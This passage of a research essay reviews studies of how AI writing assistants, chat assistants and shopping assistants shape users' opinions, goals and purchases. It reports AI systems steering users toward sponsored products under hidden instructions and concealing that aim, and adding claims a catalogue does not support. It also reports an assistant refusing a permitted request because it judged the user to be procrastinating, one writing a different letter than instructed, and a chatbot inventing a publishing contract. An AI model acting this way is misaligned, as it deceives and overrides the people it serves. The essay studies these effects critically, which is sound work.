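The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but both groups shifted as much as people who got no warning. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*). The bother of filling in a form can help explain why people keep a default after learning about it, whereas these writers could have changed their answers without that effort. But a warning that the suggestions lean one way doesn't supply the arguments they leave out, so the writer has to think of those herself while new suggestions keep arriving. She may also reasonably go on believing an argument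 from a biased source, because whether the death penalty is a cruel and unusual punishment doesn't depend on who raised the point.

The suggestions therefore work partly through the writer's reasons. If they worked only that way, one might expect a list of the same arguments to work as well. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may also adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or find that one side's points come to mind more easily afterwards. Another possibility is that people skim a list but read a sentence that appears in front of them. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

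Many of the same researchers worked on these experiments, so a replication by others would add more than a test on another topic. The models are also several generations old. A newer model might write more convincing suggestions, but this kind of influence doesn't seem to require a very capable one.

### How suggestions choose the topic

In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues investigated how people come to write what the assistant favours. They had 19 people write with a biased assistant, then interviewed each person about a replay of their session. They also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, so their figures help explain the earlier result but do not independently confirm it.

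Most of the people interviewed began to read a suggestion as soon as it appeared, often before finishing their own thought. One typed fast to stop suggestions from appearing. Others found it easier to judge a ready-made sentence than to compose one, so they mostly decided whether they agreed with the assistant instead of working out what they thought. They also agreed easily. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong".

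Suppose a writer would agree with ten points about social media, five favourable and five critical. The assistant suggests only the critical ones, and she checks each, finds it true and accepts it. Every sentence in her post states something she believes, but the post as a whole is more critical than she is. She can't prevent this by checking the suggestions more carefully, because the bias comes from which points the assistant suggests.

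This helps explain why the participants felt in control. One said the assistant hadn't influenced him, because he had turned down some of its suggestions. But the members of the aviation club could also vote against any plane, and still end up with the chairman's favourite. Even a rejected suggestion could set the topic, since some participants who disliked a suggestion spent their next sentences rebutting it.

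The session records fit these accounts. People with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. Bhat and colleagues also found that the more suggestions a person saw on a topic, the more she wrote about it, even excluding the text she accepted. That correlation arises partly because the writing shapes the suggestions, since an assistant that continues a sentence about loneliness will suggest something about loneliness. The difference between the groups doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned people to an assistant at random. The suggestions also used up much of the time they saved, as the median participant took a quarter of her text from the assistant but finished only about 10% sooner.

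Under the working definition, the biased assistant comes close to directing what people assert. The researchers chose a side, and when a writer ignored a suggestion or argued against it, the assistant suggested more text for the same side, fitted to what she had just written. But it had no information about which arguments worked on her, and it didn't push harder when she resisted. A system that learned from each rejection, as a recommendation feed does, would meet the definition more fully.

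Even an assistant that nobody has set to favour a side can alter the opinions a text expresses. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), British participants wrote paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the participant's own rating, notes or paragraph, and the participant could edit this new version. In the main study, some 10,000 readers judged the writers without knowing which version was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme when the writers had AI help, and rated the writers 7.8 points more confident.

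*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found nearly the opposite with essays on whether money buys happiness. The share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a language model than among people who wrote without one. The two results may be compatible, since a model given the writer's opinion may state it more strongly than she would, while one given only a question may avoid taking sides. Either way, these assistants influence what people appear to think without directing it, because the change is a by-product.

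### A word from a colleague, a word from a machine

People don't normally worry about accepting a suggestion from a friend. *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) describes someone at a conference giving her opinion of the philosopher Gilles Deleuze. She says he is inspiring, but she stops partway through criticizing his writing because she can't find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse," and she thanks him and finishes her sentence with it. She already held the opinion, and the colleague only helped her express it.

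A machine that suggests a writer's next word could be treated as part of her thinking. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998 that the mind can extend into objects outside the body. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes addresses in a notebook. When he looks up the address of a museum, the notebook does for him what memory does for other people, so Clark and Chalmers count it as part of his mind. To qualify, an object must be reliable and easily available, and its user must trust it.

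A writing assistant may meet these conditions well, but Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think they are the wrong test for a tool that generates content. Otto's notebook contains only what he put there. With a passive tool like this, smooth and trusting use is a sign that the tool responds to its user and to nobody else. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo contrast the notebook with a smart tennis racket that corrects the player's stroke as she makes it. She may feel that she is simply playing well, although the racket is anticipating and changing her movements. Smooth use then shows only that she hasn't noticed the second source of control. The participants who came to trust the biased assistant and accepted sentences without reading them to the end were in much the same position.

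Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo don't treat the assistant as a conversation partner either, because they don't think such systems are agents with purposes of their own. They therefore propose a category called "midtended cognition", between intended creation, which the person directs from within, and thought extended into tools. It occurs when a system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally makes something, and the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the result. People can also do this with each other, as when jazz musicians improvise.

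They describe such collaborations by their width and depth. Width is how much of the context and the person's history the system responds to, and depth is how finely its contributions mix with hers.

| Level | Width, for academic writing | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the last word | a finished work |
| 1 | the sentence so far | a sentence or paragraph |
| 2 | the whole text | a word or musical note |
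| 3 | chosen documents, such as notes and papers to cite | a letter, or a movement below awareness |
| 4 | everything the person has written and read | the body, as with a prosthesis |
| 5 | | the brain |

Exchanging whole works or passages is conversation, and midtended cognition begins with smaller contributions. The paragraphs in Röttger and colleagues' study therefore count as conversation. The clearest examples of midtended cognition in the 2023 experiment are the quarter of sentences that the participant began and the assistant completed, or that the assistant began and the participant completed.

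Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo accept only in part that width makes the result more authentic. A system with access to everything a person has written should suggest what she would have said anyway, but a company can also fit that system to its own interests without her knowledge. In their example, a diner is hesitating over the wine when her AI glasses suggest one that suits the fish, the weather and her tastes. She might well have picked it herself, but the same is true of two other wines on the list, and the glasses suggested this one because its maker had paid.

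The definition of midtended cognition also has a weakness, because it relies on the person's sense of authorship, which people in the experiments kept even as a biased assistant changed what they wrote. The category therefore describes how the text came about, but it can include both a writer nobody is steering and one following someone else's agenda.

### Whether accepting a suggestion makes it one's own

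There is a good case that a suggested sentence expresses the writer's own view once she accepts it. People get most of their vocabulary and many of their opinions from others, and we don't usually think a student's view belongs to the teacher who first explained it. The writer also becomes answerable for a sentence when she reads and accepts it. If she accepts one claiming that social media causes loneliness and a reader disputes it, she can't defend the claim by replying that the assistant suggested it.

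The Deleuze example supports this view best, because the speaker had a standard for judging her colleague's word and would have rejected "cheerful". When Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo gave ChatGPT a similar unfinished sentence, it answered "dense and abstract for some readers." The adjectives would suit her, but the last three words turn a criticism of Deleuze into a remark about his readers. A speaker who knows what she thinks can leave them out. The participant who had meant to praise social media also had a standard, but he applied a weaker one and checked only whether the suggestions were true. They were, but they still replaced the post he had planned.

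Many people would judge AI writing by whether the user stands by the text afterwards, and by this measure it does very well. Participants in the main study by Röttger and colleagues edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases preferred it to their own. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better. This could sometimes be true, since a clumsy writer may recognise her view in someone else's clearer words. But participants also disliked the idea of AI making their opinions look more extreme, and the AI's paragraphs did this. In a follow-up study, warning participants about this effect did not reliably change how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it.

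There is also a general reason to distrust such endorsements. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment in which they showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only a minority of the swaps. When they missed one, they readily gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected, and some mentioned details that only this face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this "choice blindness". In a later study, they secretly reversed people's answers to a questionnaire on moral issues, and many participants then defended the opposite of what they had marked.

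Choice blindness shows that people can sincerely give reasons for a choice when those reasons did not produce it. So if a writer can explain why loneliness is the worst effect of social media, this is weak evidence that she would have raised the subject herself, or that nobody steered her towards it. The comparison with a writing assistant is imperfect, though, because nobody secretly swaps the writer's text. She sees the suggestion and presses the key herself, so choice blindness doesn't show that she never chose the sentence.

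Her memory of what she used to think is not a reliable check either. At the end of the 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had believed before taking part, and the assistant had shifted those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the bias straight after they had finished writing. These people passed the test of endorsement in a literal sense, since they learned how their opinions had arisen and still held them. They may have thought it over and approved, or they may have compared their new opinions with a memory that had shifted in the same direction.

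A record made beforehand is better evidence of what a writer thought than memory is. Naaman told Science News that he now turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea started with him. The participants in Röttger and colleagues' study also wrote their own paragraphs first, and most still preferred the AI's version. Changing the model's input made more difference. The average distortion fell by about half when the model worked from the writer's full paragraph instead of only a rating.

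## A chat assistant that settles what the user left open

A user often types one sentence to a chat assistant and gets back a finished itinerary, essay or program containing dozens of choices she didn't mention. Her request expresses a partial plan, and the assistant settles much of the rest before she has thought about it.

### Indifferent, unsaid or undecided

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to plan a dinner for her father's seventieth birthday. It writes a complete plan, with invitations to go out on Monday at noon, a table at an Italian restaurant and a guest list that begins with "all his children". She keeps the time for the invitations because any hour would do. She changes the restaurant to her own house, because her father hates eating out and she had always meant to hold the dinner there. Her brother hasn't spoken to their father for three years, and she has been avoiding the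 question of whether to invite him. When she reads "all his children", she decides to invite him.

In Ram and colleagues' terms, the time was underconstrained, the venue was underexpressed and the brother's invitation was indeterminate. The assistant's choice of noon did not change what she wanted, because two o'clock would have satisfied her equally well. She already knew what she wanted for the venue, so the assistant could only get it right or wrong. She had no answer yet about her brother, though she was not indifferent, and she formed the standard for judging the guest list while reading it. If the assistant had written "keep it to eight close friends", she might have let the question drop. The brother's invitation was therefore the only detail on which the assistant helped form an intention she cares about. It did so by accident, since it had no information about him.

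An assistant can also change a decision that a user has already made. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studies assistants that give more weight to what they learned about a user in earlier exchanges than to her current instruction. In one public report that Yang collected, a user asked for a last image prompt, and the assistant refused because the user had announced several "final" attempts that day and seemed to be procrastinating. Yang then ran an experiment with 360 people. When the assistant wrote a letter of suspension instead of the cancellation it was supposed to write, 75% of participants sent it. Eleven of them still gave cancellation as their final intention, so they had done something they did not intend. The others had apparently given up the plan to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent followed the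 instruction.

A settled intention is therefore less secure than Bratman's account of stability might suggest, at least when a finished letter is ready to send. But anyone can compare the letter with the participants' earlier instruction. The woman planning the dinner had made no earlier decision about her brother, so there is nothing to compare the guest list with.

It isn't always possible to tell from a transcript which kind of gap the assistant filled. If the woman had accepted the whole plan in a hurry, the log would look the same for all three details. Ram and colleagues make a similar point about design. The same follow-up question can help one user state a preference she already has and help another discover one.

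The researchers screened 1,352 records published since 2016 at eleven venues for research on human-computer interaction, and kept 198 papers on systems that produce something open-ended, such as text, code or a design. Two of them coded 50 papers independently, resolved their disagreements and split the rest. They found that systems tend to supply a default when a detail is underconstrained, ask the user to confirm or correct a guess when it is underexpressed, and generate candidates when it is indeterminate. But in all three situations, systems often produce something first and let the user react, because drafts have become easy to generate. This suits users who are undecided, but those who know what they want may find it quicker to describe it themselves.

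Ram and colleagues also recorded the "provenance" of each intent, meaning who determined the system's reading of the request. In the most common pattern, the user and the system determined it together, often because the system offered options and the user picked one. In such cases, they write, "a different candidate set would have produced a different intent". This is plausible, but they couldn't test it because they worked from published descriptions of systems, which don't show what users were thinking. If the woman had begun by typing "plan a dinner and invite my brother", the intent would count as hers alone, even if another assistant had given her the idea the night before.

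They warn that repeated suggestions can lead to "induced" intents, which users come to believe were their own idea. As a remedy, they propose that systems record who introduced what. Few of the systems they reviewed do this.

### Who adds the requirements

It is possible to reconstruct such a record from an ordinary chat log, though imperfectly. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built a program called CoTrace for this purpose. It uses language models to analyse a conversation in four steps:

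1. It splits each message into single actions and labels each one as shaping the goal, carrying it out or neither. It also identifies the outcomes that the conversation is meant to produce, such as an itinerary for a day in Manhattan.
2. It breaks each outcome into requirements, the smallest conditions that one can check with a yes or no, such as "include a rest stop after lunch".
3. It looks for the actions that influenced each requirement and scores their influence. An action that states or changes the requirement scores 4 or 5, and one that only prompted it scores from 1 to 3.
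4. It adds up the scores for each speaker, separately for shaping and carrying out.

Suppose the assistant remarks that the afternoon looks tiring, and the user then asks for a rest stop. Her request scores 5. If the remark scores 3 and counts as shaping, the assistant gets 3 of the 8 points for shaping this requirement, or about 38%. Now suppose the assistant made no remark, but its itinerary included a three-hour walk after lunch, and this prompted her request. Writing the itinerary counts as carrying out the goal, so the user gets all the credit for shaping the requirement.

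Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 logs of real conversations with commercial chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The assistants did between 11% and 26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the task, and nearly all of the execution. Their share of the goal-shaping rose as goals became more specific. They rarely introduced an overall objective, but they contributed about 33% of the individual requirements in writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. Users mostly supplied the distal intention, and the assistants filled in a good part of the detail.

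The range of 11% to 26% probably leaves out some of the assistants' influence because of how CoTrace treats drafts. Kim and colleagues sorted 30 user-created requirements by hand and found that 18 were responses to a draft, a plan or other material from the assistant. But a draft can prompt a requirement by getting something wrong, as with the restaurant in the birthday plan, and then the assistant has only led the user to state what she already wanted. CoTrace can't tell whether a draft gave the user a new goal or led her to state an existing one, because it considers only stated goals. It also gives an assistant the same credit for guessing an unspoken wish as for inventing a requirement the user hadn't thought of.

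How the user asks greatly affects how much the assistant decides. In simulations, Kim and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro play both the user and the assistant. The assistant created 30.65% of the requirements with an ordinary simulated user, 51.47% when the user asked open questions or invited it to continue, and 69.64% when the user was vague. In one session, the vague user suggested that two navigation problems "might be relevant" to a review of related research. The assistant then required the review to be a single flowing narrative without subheadings.

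The size of the increase is less certain than its reported decimal places would imply. Kim and colleagues tested two interfaces, and vagueness raised the assistant's share by about 32 percentage points in one and 18 in the other, both less than the overall rise of 39. The overall figure may give more weight to sessions with many requirements. In addition, the users were simulated by language models instructed to sound unsure, and they had nothing at stake. The simulation is good evidence that assistants readily fill gaps, but it can't show how a person's intentions develop afterward.

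Assistants also tended to act at once on requirements they had introduced themselves. In the simulations, they fully carried out 35.3% of these in the same turn, so a user would first see those decisions in finished work. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this premature execution when it happens before the user has worked out what she wants. A polished essay can commit a user to an argument she might otherwise have dropped. A burnt-out user who asks how to be more productive may get useful tips and leave satisfied without having considered why she is tired.

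Jo and colleagues want developers to train assistants to recognise how far a user has got with a task and to leave the early decisions to her. They tried two systems designed for longer conversations and judged the results informally. One still produced finished work too soon, while the other asked generic questions that delayed useful help. Waiting has a drawback in the birthday example too. If the assistant had asked "Whom would you like to invite?", the woman could have listed the easy names and kept avoiding the question of her brother. Whether she is better off with the question or the draft depends on things about her that the assistant doesn't know.

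Kim and colleagues also studied how well people judge an assistant's part in their plans. Ten participants planned a trip with an assistant, rated its contribution and their own on a five-point scale, and rated both again after seeing CoTrace's analysis. The largest change was in the credit they gave themselves for carrying out the work, which fell by 1.8 points. Their ratings of the assistant's part in shaping the goals changed by 1.6 points on average, but some rose and others fell, so the average rating fell by 0.4. This suggests that participants were unsure how much the assistant had shaped their goals, but did not generally underestimate it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have adjusted their ratings to match the numbers on the screen.

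One participant agreed with the final plan but "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Another complained that CoTrace gave no credit for the mental work of choosing among the assistant's options. This is a serious omission for studying intentions, because a user may type "that one" either after considering five proposals carefully or just to accept the first.

All these figures depend on language models as judges. One of the researchers checked more than a hundred items at each step and found 92% to 97% of them correct, but this check can't reveal requirements that the judge missed. Most of the errors in labelling influence credited the wrong party. In some cases, the judge mainly credited the user for requirements that the assistant had derived from her broad goal, as assistants do when a request is vague. When Kim and colleagues corrupted up to 30% of the labels at random, their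 main findings usually held. But a consistent bias towards one party would distort the findings more than random errors, and judges differ in how often they trace requirements to the assistant. GPT-5.2, their main judge, traced 37% of requirements to something the assistant wrote, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B traced 77%.

### When the user asks what to do

The people in these logs usually brought their own goal. Other people ask an assistant whether to leave a partner, or what kind of person they are. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such exchanges in 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025.

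They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own or her actions don't fit her values. Conversations rarely reveal what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. In their example, a doctor has this potential because he controls a patient's access to medicines and much of her understanding of her own health. Whether he disempowers her depends on how he uses his position.

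Claude itself rated the conversations on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave the approximate rates below in its account of the study.

| Potential for | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents facts | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
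| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The bottom row is the most relevant to intentions. Severe cases are rare, but they require a user to hand over decisions in several areas of life within one conversation, which few people do. The moderate level covers users who repeatedly ask what to do about significant matters, and about 1 conversation in 113 reached it. Potential of all three kinds was more common when the subject was personal. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

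One group of users kept asking Claude what to write to a romantic interest, across 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. The users seemed to send the messages with little or no change and then came back for the next one. The distal intention to win someone over was probably their own, but nearly every proximal intention came from Claude.

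This still may not meet the working definition of directing an intention. According to Anthropic, Claude gave users the answers they asked for without pushing them in a particular direction, and they accepted those answers with little resistance. If so, a user who disliked a message could have gotten a different one, and Claude would not have tried to bring her back to the first. The evidence for this is limited because users seldom objected, so Claude had few occasions to persist.

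Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation. But ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against her values or made an inauthentic value judgement. Anthropic interprets this as a gap between how users see such exchanges at the time and how they experience them afterwards.

Part of the gap may come from the method. Sharma and colleagues counted expressions of regret among their signs, and people who regret taking advice are unlikely to rate it highly. A user whose borrowed message got her a date would probably express no regret, so the classifier might never count her. The one exception fits this explanation, since users who adopted false beliefs and acted on them could be counted without regretting anything, and they kept giving good ratings. Regret is also an uncertain guide to whether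 an action was one's own, because people are quicker to disown a message that failed.

Signs of actual disempowerment were rarer than the potential for it, and they don't confirm that it happened. Among the 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in about 720 (0.048%) and had acted against their own values in about 270 (0.018%). They regard these figures as lower bounds, because many people who regret following advice never return to tell the assistant.

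Anthropic was studying its own product, and two of the paper's four authors list it as their affiliation. Outsiders can't read the private conversations to check the ratings. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but with only four levels this is a loose standard, and even a few mistakes can distort a rate of 1 in 6,000. The company also has an interest in concluding that users gave up their judgement voluntarily. But it published some unwelcome results. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons it could not determine. Users' high ratings of such conversations are also unwelcome, because developers use people's preferences to train assistants. Williams and colleagues showed with simulated users that training on user feedback can produce assistants that manipulate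 people.

### Whether asking makes the answer one's own

People who ask for direction may seem to have no complaint when they get it. A climber hires a guide and asks him to tell her where to put her feet. He selects each hold and corrects her when she reaches for another. This fully meets the working definition of direction, even though she asked for it. Nothing is wrong with it, and her request helps explain why he was entitled to direct her.

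In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz explains when someone may properly let another's decision replace her own. He argues that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the person. The authority is normally legitimate if she is likely to act on those reasons better by following its directives than by trying to work out for herself what to do. She should then let a directive replace her own weighing of those reasons, rather than treating it as one more reason to weigh. When two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, for example, they give up acting on their own view of the case. An assistant normally advises rather than commands, but a user who asks what to do and acts on the answer without further thought gives it the arbitrator's role.

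By this standard, it can be sensible to let an assistant decide which tax form to file, because the right answer depends on rules that already apply to the user, and the assistant may well know them better. Calling an assistant "Master", as some Claude users did, does not show that it is a better judge. Raz also recognised that in some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing a partner is an example, and writing to a partner may be another. The recipient of a love letter wants to know what the sender feels, and a letter that Claude composed is poor evidence of that, even if it has the effect the sender wanted.

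Raz's test is hard for a user to apply, because she has to know when the assistant is likely to be right. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, treat autonomy as a combination of skilled competence and authentic values, and argue that competence includes knowing when to doubt one's tools. People can see when a shovel is broken, and radiologists learn to recognise when a patient's breathing will spoil a scan. AI systems usually give no such warning, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. So the user may trust the assistant too much in some cases and too little in others.

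Skill can also fade or fail to develop. In a study that Buijsman and colleagues cite, students wrote better comments on one another's work with an AI tool, but did significantly worse when the tool was taken away. Buijsman and colleagues don't object to every such loss, because a programmer who can no longer write code alone may still achieve more with an assistant than she used to without one. They worry more about people losing the ability to make decisions or control their own values.

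Such a loss creates a problem for Raz's test, which compares the adviser with the person as she is now. Suppose someone has for five years asked an assistant about every quarrel with her friends, and has become a poor judge of quarrels. The assistant is now more likely than she is to be right, so its authority over her looks better justified than at the start, partly because she has relied on it. A defender of the test could reply that she always had reason to maintain her own judgement, and that a good adviser would have taken this into account.

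Another difficulty arises when a user asks for help with a goal she is still forming. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, uses Edna Ullmann-Margalit's account of big decisions, which change a person's life and are hard to reverse. In Ullmann-Margalit's sense, a person opts when she faces such a decision as her own, aware of the life she is giving up. She can also be converted, when something overrides her agency and gives her a new outlook, or drift into a future through inertia. Ji argues that AI systems can make people appear to opt when they are drifting or being converted. For example, a user may choose from a list of careers ranked by how well they suit her without seeing that the ranking has already determined which futures seem realistic.

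Ji's most striking example is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry. A chatbot praised his poems for months, then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and told him where to meet an agent to sign it, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to Hangzhou to ask the company for an explanation. The guard's intention to attend the meeting depended on the chatbot, and he plainly did not stand by it once he knew the facts. But ordinary deception explains the case, so it is weak evidence for a new kind of illusion. The ranked careers are a better test, but parents, teachers and careers advisers also make some futures look realistic and others not, and Ji offers no measure of whether AI systems weaken people's agency more than these people do.

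Ji's argument is more useful as a limit on Raz's. An authority is supposed to track reasons that already apply to the person, but a student choosing a career may not yet have settled what she wants from her work. This is an indeterminate detail like the brother's invitation, but much larger. Asking her later whether she endorses the choice will not help much, because her working life will have shaped the values she judges it by. An assistant may well be better than she is at estimating her chances of finding a job as a programmer, but it has no such advantage in predicting how much programming will matter to her at forty, because that depends partly on what she decides now.

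## A shopping assistant that favours a sponsor

Choosing a novel or a refrigerator matters much less than choosing a career, and the user usually has a clearer idea of what she wants. But companies will pay to influence what she buys. Suppose a woman asks a chat assistant for a crime novel for a long train journey. It offers five that fit her request, and a publisher has paid the assistant's operator to promote one of them. The assistant describes that one warmly and at length, and mentions that another starts slowly. She picks the promoted novel. Researchers have tested assistants like this on people.

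### What a biased assistant can sell

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), Werner, Soraperra and colleagues asked people to make a hypothetical choice between two products. An assistant built on GPT-4 asked about their preferences and subtly promoted one of the two, under instructions not to lie. The researchers varied which product it favoured, and estimated that about 36% of participants would have switched if it had favoured the other one. The operator could get those people to choose whichever product it wanted, which is control in Dennett's sense, though over a very small range. The experiment had no unbiased assistant, so the figure doesn't show how many people chose differently than they would have with neutral help. If the assistant was equally persuasive in both directions, it shifted about 18%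 of participants towards whichever product it favoured.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, included a neutral assistant for comparison. Their 233 participants worked through invented scenarios about either purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. When the assistant had hidden orders to promote a harmful option, participants moved to a harmful option in about 61% of the purchase scenarios. Adding a set of psychological tactics made almost no difference. With the neutral assistant, the figure was 28% in the paper's results section and 36% in its abstract. Either way, many people made worse choices after talking to an assistant meant to help them, so only part of the 61% is due to the hidden orders. The experiment was also small, with about 39 people in each of its six groups.

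*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the largest experiment, in which 2,012 American e-book readers each chose a real book to receive from a catalogue of nearly 5,500. A random fifth of the books each person saw counted as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one chat group, sponsored books came first but had neutral descriptions. In the other three, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to choose a sponsored book. One of these three groups also got a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the researchers told the model to hide what it was doing.

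| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion, labelled | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat with persuasion, concealed | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

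Every group saw some promotion, so the results have to be compared with chance, which would give 20%, or with the two groups in which sponsored books were merely listed first. Position had little effect in either group. In a chat, persuasion raised the share buying sponsored books by 34 percentage points over position alone. If the persuasion put nobody off the sponsored books, a person in that group who bought one had a 56% chance of having done so because of the persuasion. That is almost the same as the chance that a member of the pension plan was in it because of the default.

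The persuading assistant fits the working definition of directing an intention better than the feed or the writing assistant does. Its operator has chosen what the shopper should intend, which is to get a sponsored book. If she rejects one and asks for other suggestions, the next five include another sponsored book, and the assistant can use what she has just said to recommend it. But her distal intention is still to find a good crime novel, and the assistant targets only her proximal intention.

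Salvi and colleagues also examined how the models persuaded people. The models praised nearly every sponsored book, so praise could not explain why some shoppers chose one and others didn't. The best predictors of choosing a sponsored book were caveats about the other books and short, flat descriptions of them. Sponsored books got 67 more words on average. The models seldom contradicted the catalogue, but they often added plausible claims about a book's reception that it didn't support. These findings are correlations, and a model may have used more of a tactic with shoppers who were already responding to it. If the tactics did cause the choices, much of the influence came from how the assistant treated the other four books, and a shopper who checked only its claims about the sponsored one would miss that.

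### What shoppers notice and what labels change

In Werner and colleagues' experiment, 61% of participants noticed that the assistant was trying to influence them, perhaps because favouritism is easy to see when there are only two products. The assistant still influenced these participants, but less than it influenced those who didn't notice. In the book experiment, only 22% of the persuasion group reported any bias, though those who did were usually right about which books the assistant had promoted. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, or zero if the participant reported no bias, so it reflects both how many people reported bias and how accurate they were.

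The warning and labels reduced the share choosing a sponsored book by less than six percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The detection score was only 35%, even in a group that could see which books were sponsored. Some participants may have read the label without taking it as a sign of bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the labels identified the promoted book but did not lead people to see the assistant's arguments as part of the promotion.

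An experiment on political persuasion supports this explanation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot had no label, and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as AI. It isn't surprising that the label made little difference, because nearly everyone in both groups knew they were talking to an AI. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend, its method and the order to conceal its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. This disclosure was much more specific than the warnings that had failed to protect users of biased writing assistants. Shoppers might react differently, and the experiment used policies on which AI was known to be persuasive.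 But the result suggests that people need to know what the assistant is trying to get them to do, and how.

Making people trust an assistant less doesn't necessarily protect them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people, explicit warnings that a chatbot was sycophantic slightly lowered trust in it but did not reduce its influence.

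Users may be able to defend themselves by changing how they ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, after a gentle instruction from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In the paper's own tests, a short request from the user for a table stopped sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table presumably makes it harder to say a lot about one product and little about the rest. However, these experiments tested models rather than shoppers, and a shopper who suspects nothing has no reason to ask for a table.

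### Whether buyers stand by their choice

After choosing a book, participants in Salvi and colleagues' experiment could keep it or take one dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. The researchers infer that the persuasion had really convinced people, since those who had merely given in would have taken the money.

The evidence for this is weak. Most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so few can have felt strongly about their choice. Participants may also have lost little by taking the sponsored book, because in the chat groups it was always one of the five closest matches to the search. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cautions that the test found no significant decline in one measured outcome, which doesn't rule out that buyers were worse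 off.

The researchers then told participants about the sponsorship and let them choose again. In each persuasion group, the share who kept their book fell by about five points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it before. These figures include people with unsponsored books, who had less reason to change their minds, so the drop among buyers of sponsored books may have been larger. The labelled group already knew which books were sponsored but changed as much as the other two, so they may have objected to learning how the assistant had treated them. They may also have reacted to the debriefing, which described the experiment as a study of manipulation.

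Most of those who had kept their book still kept it. This is some evidence that they endorsed their choice, and better evidence than the writing experiments provide, because participants would have earned a dollar by changing their minds. But it doesn't rule out that someone directed them, just as Tonya's gratitude doesn't rule out that Irving manipulated her.

### Advertising in chat assistants

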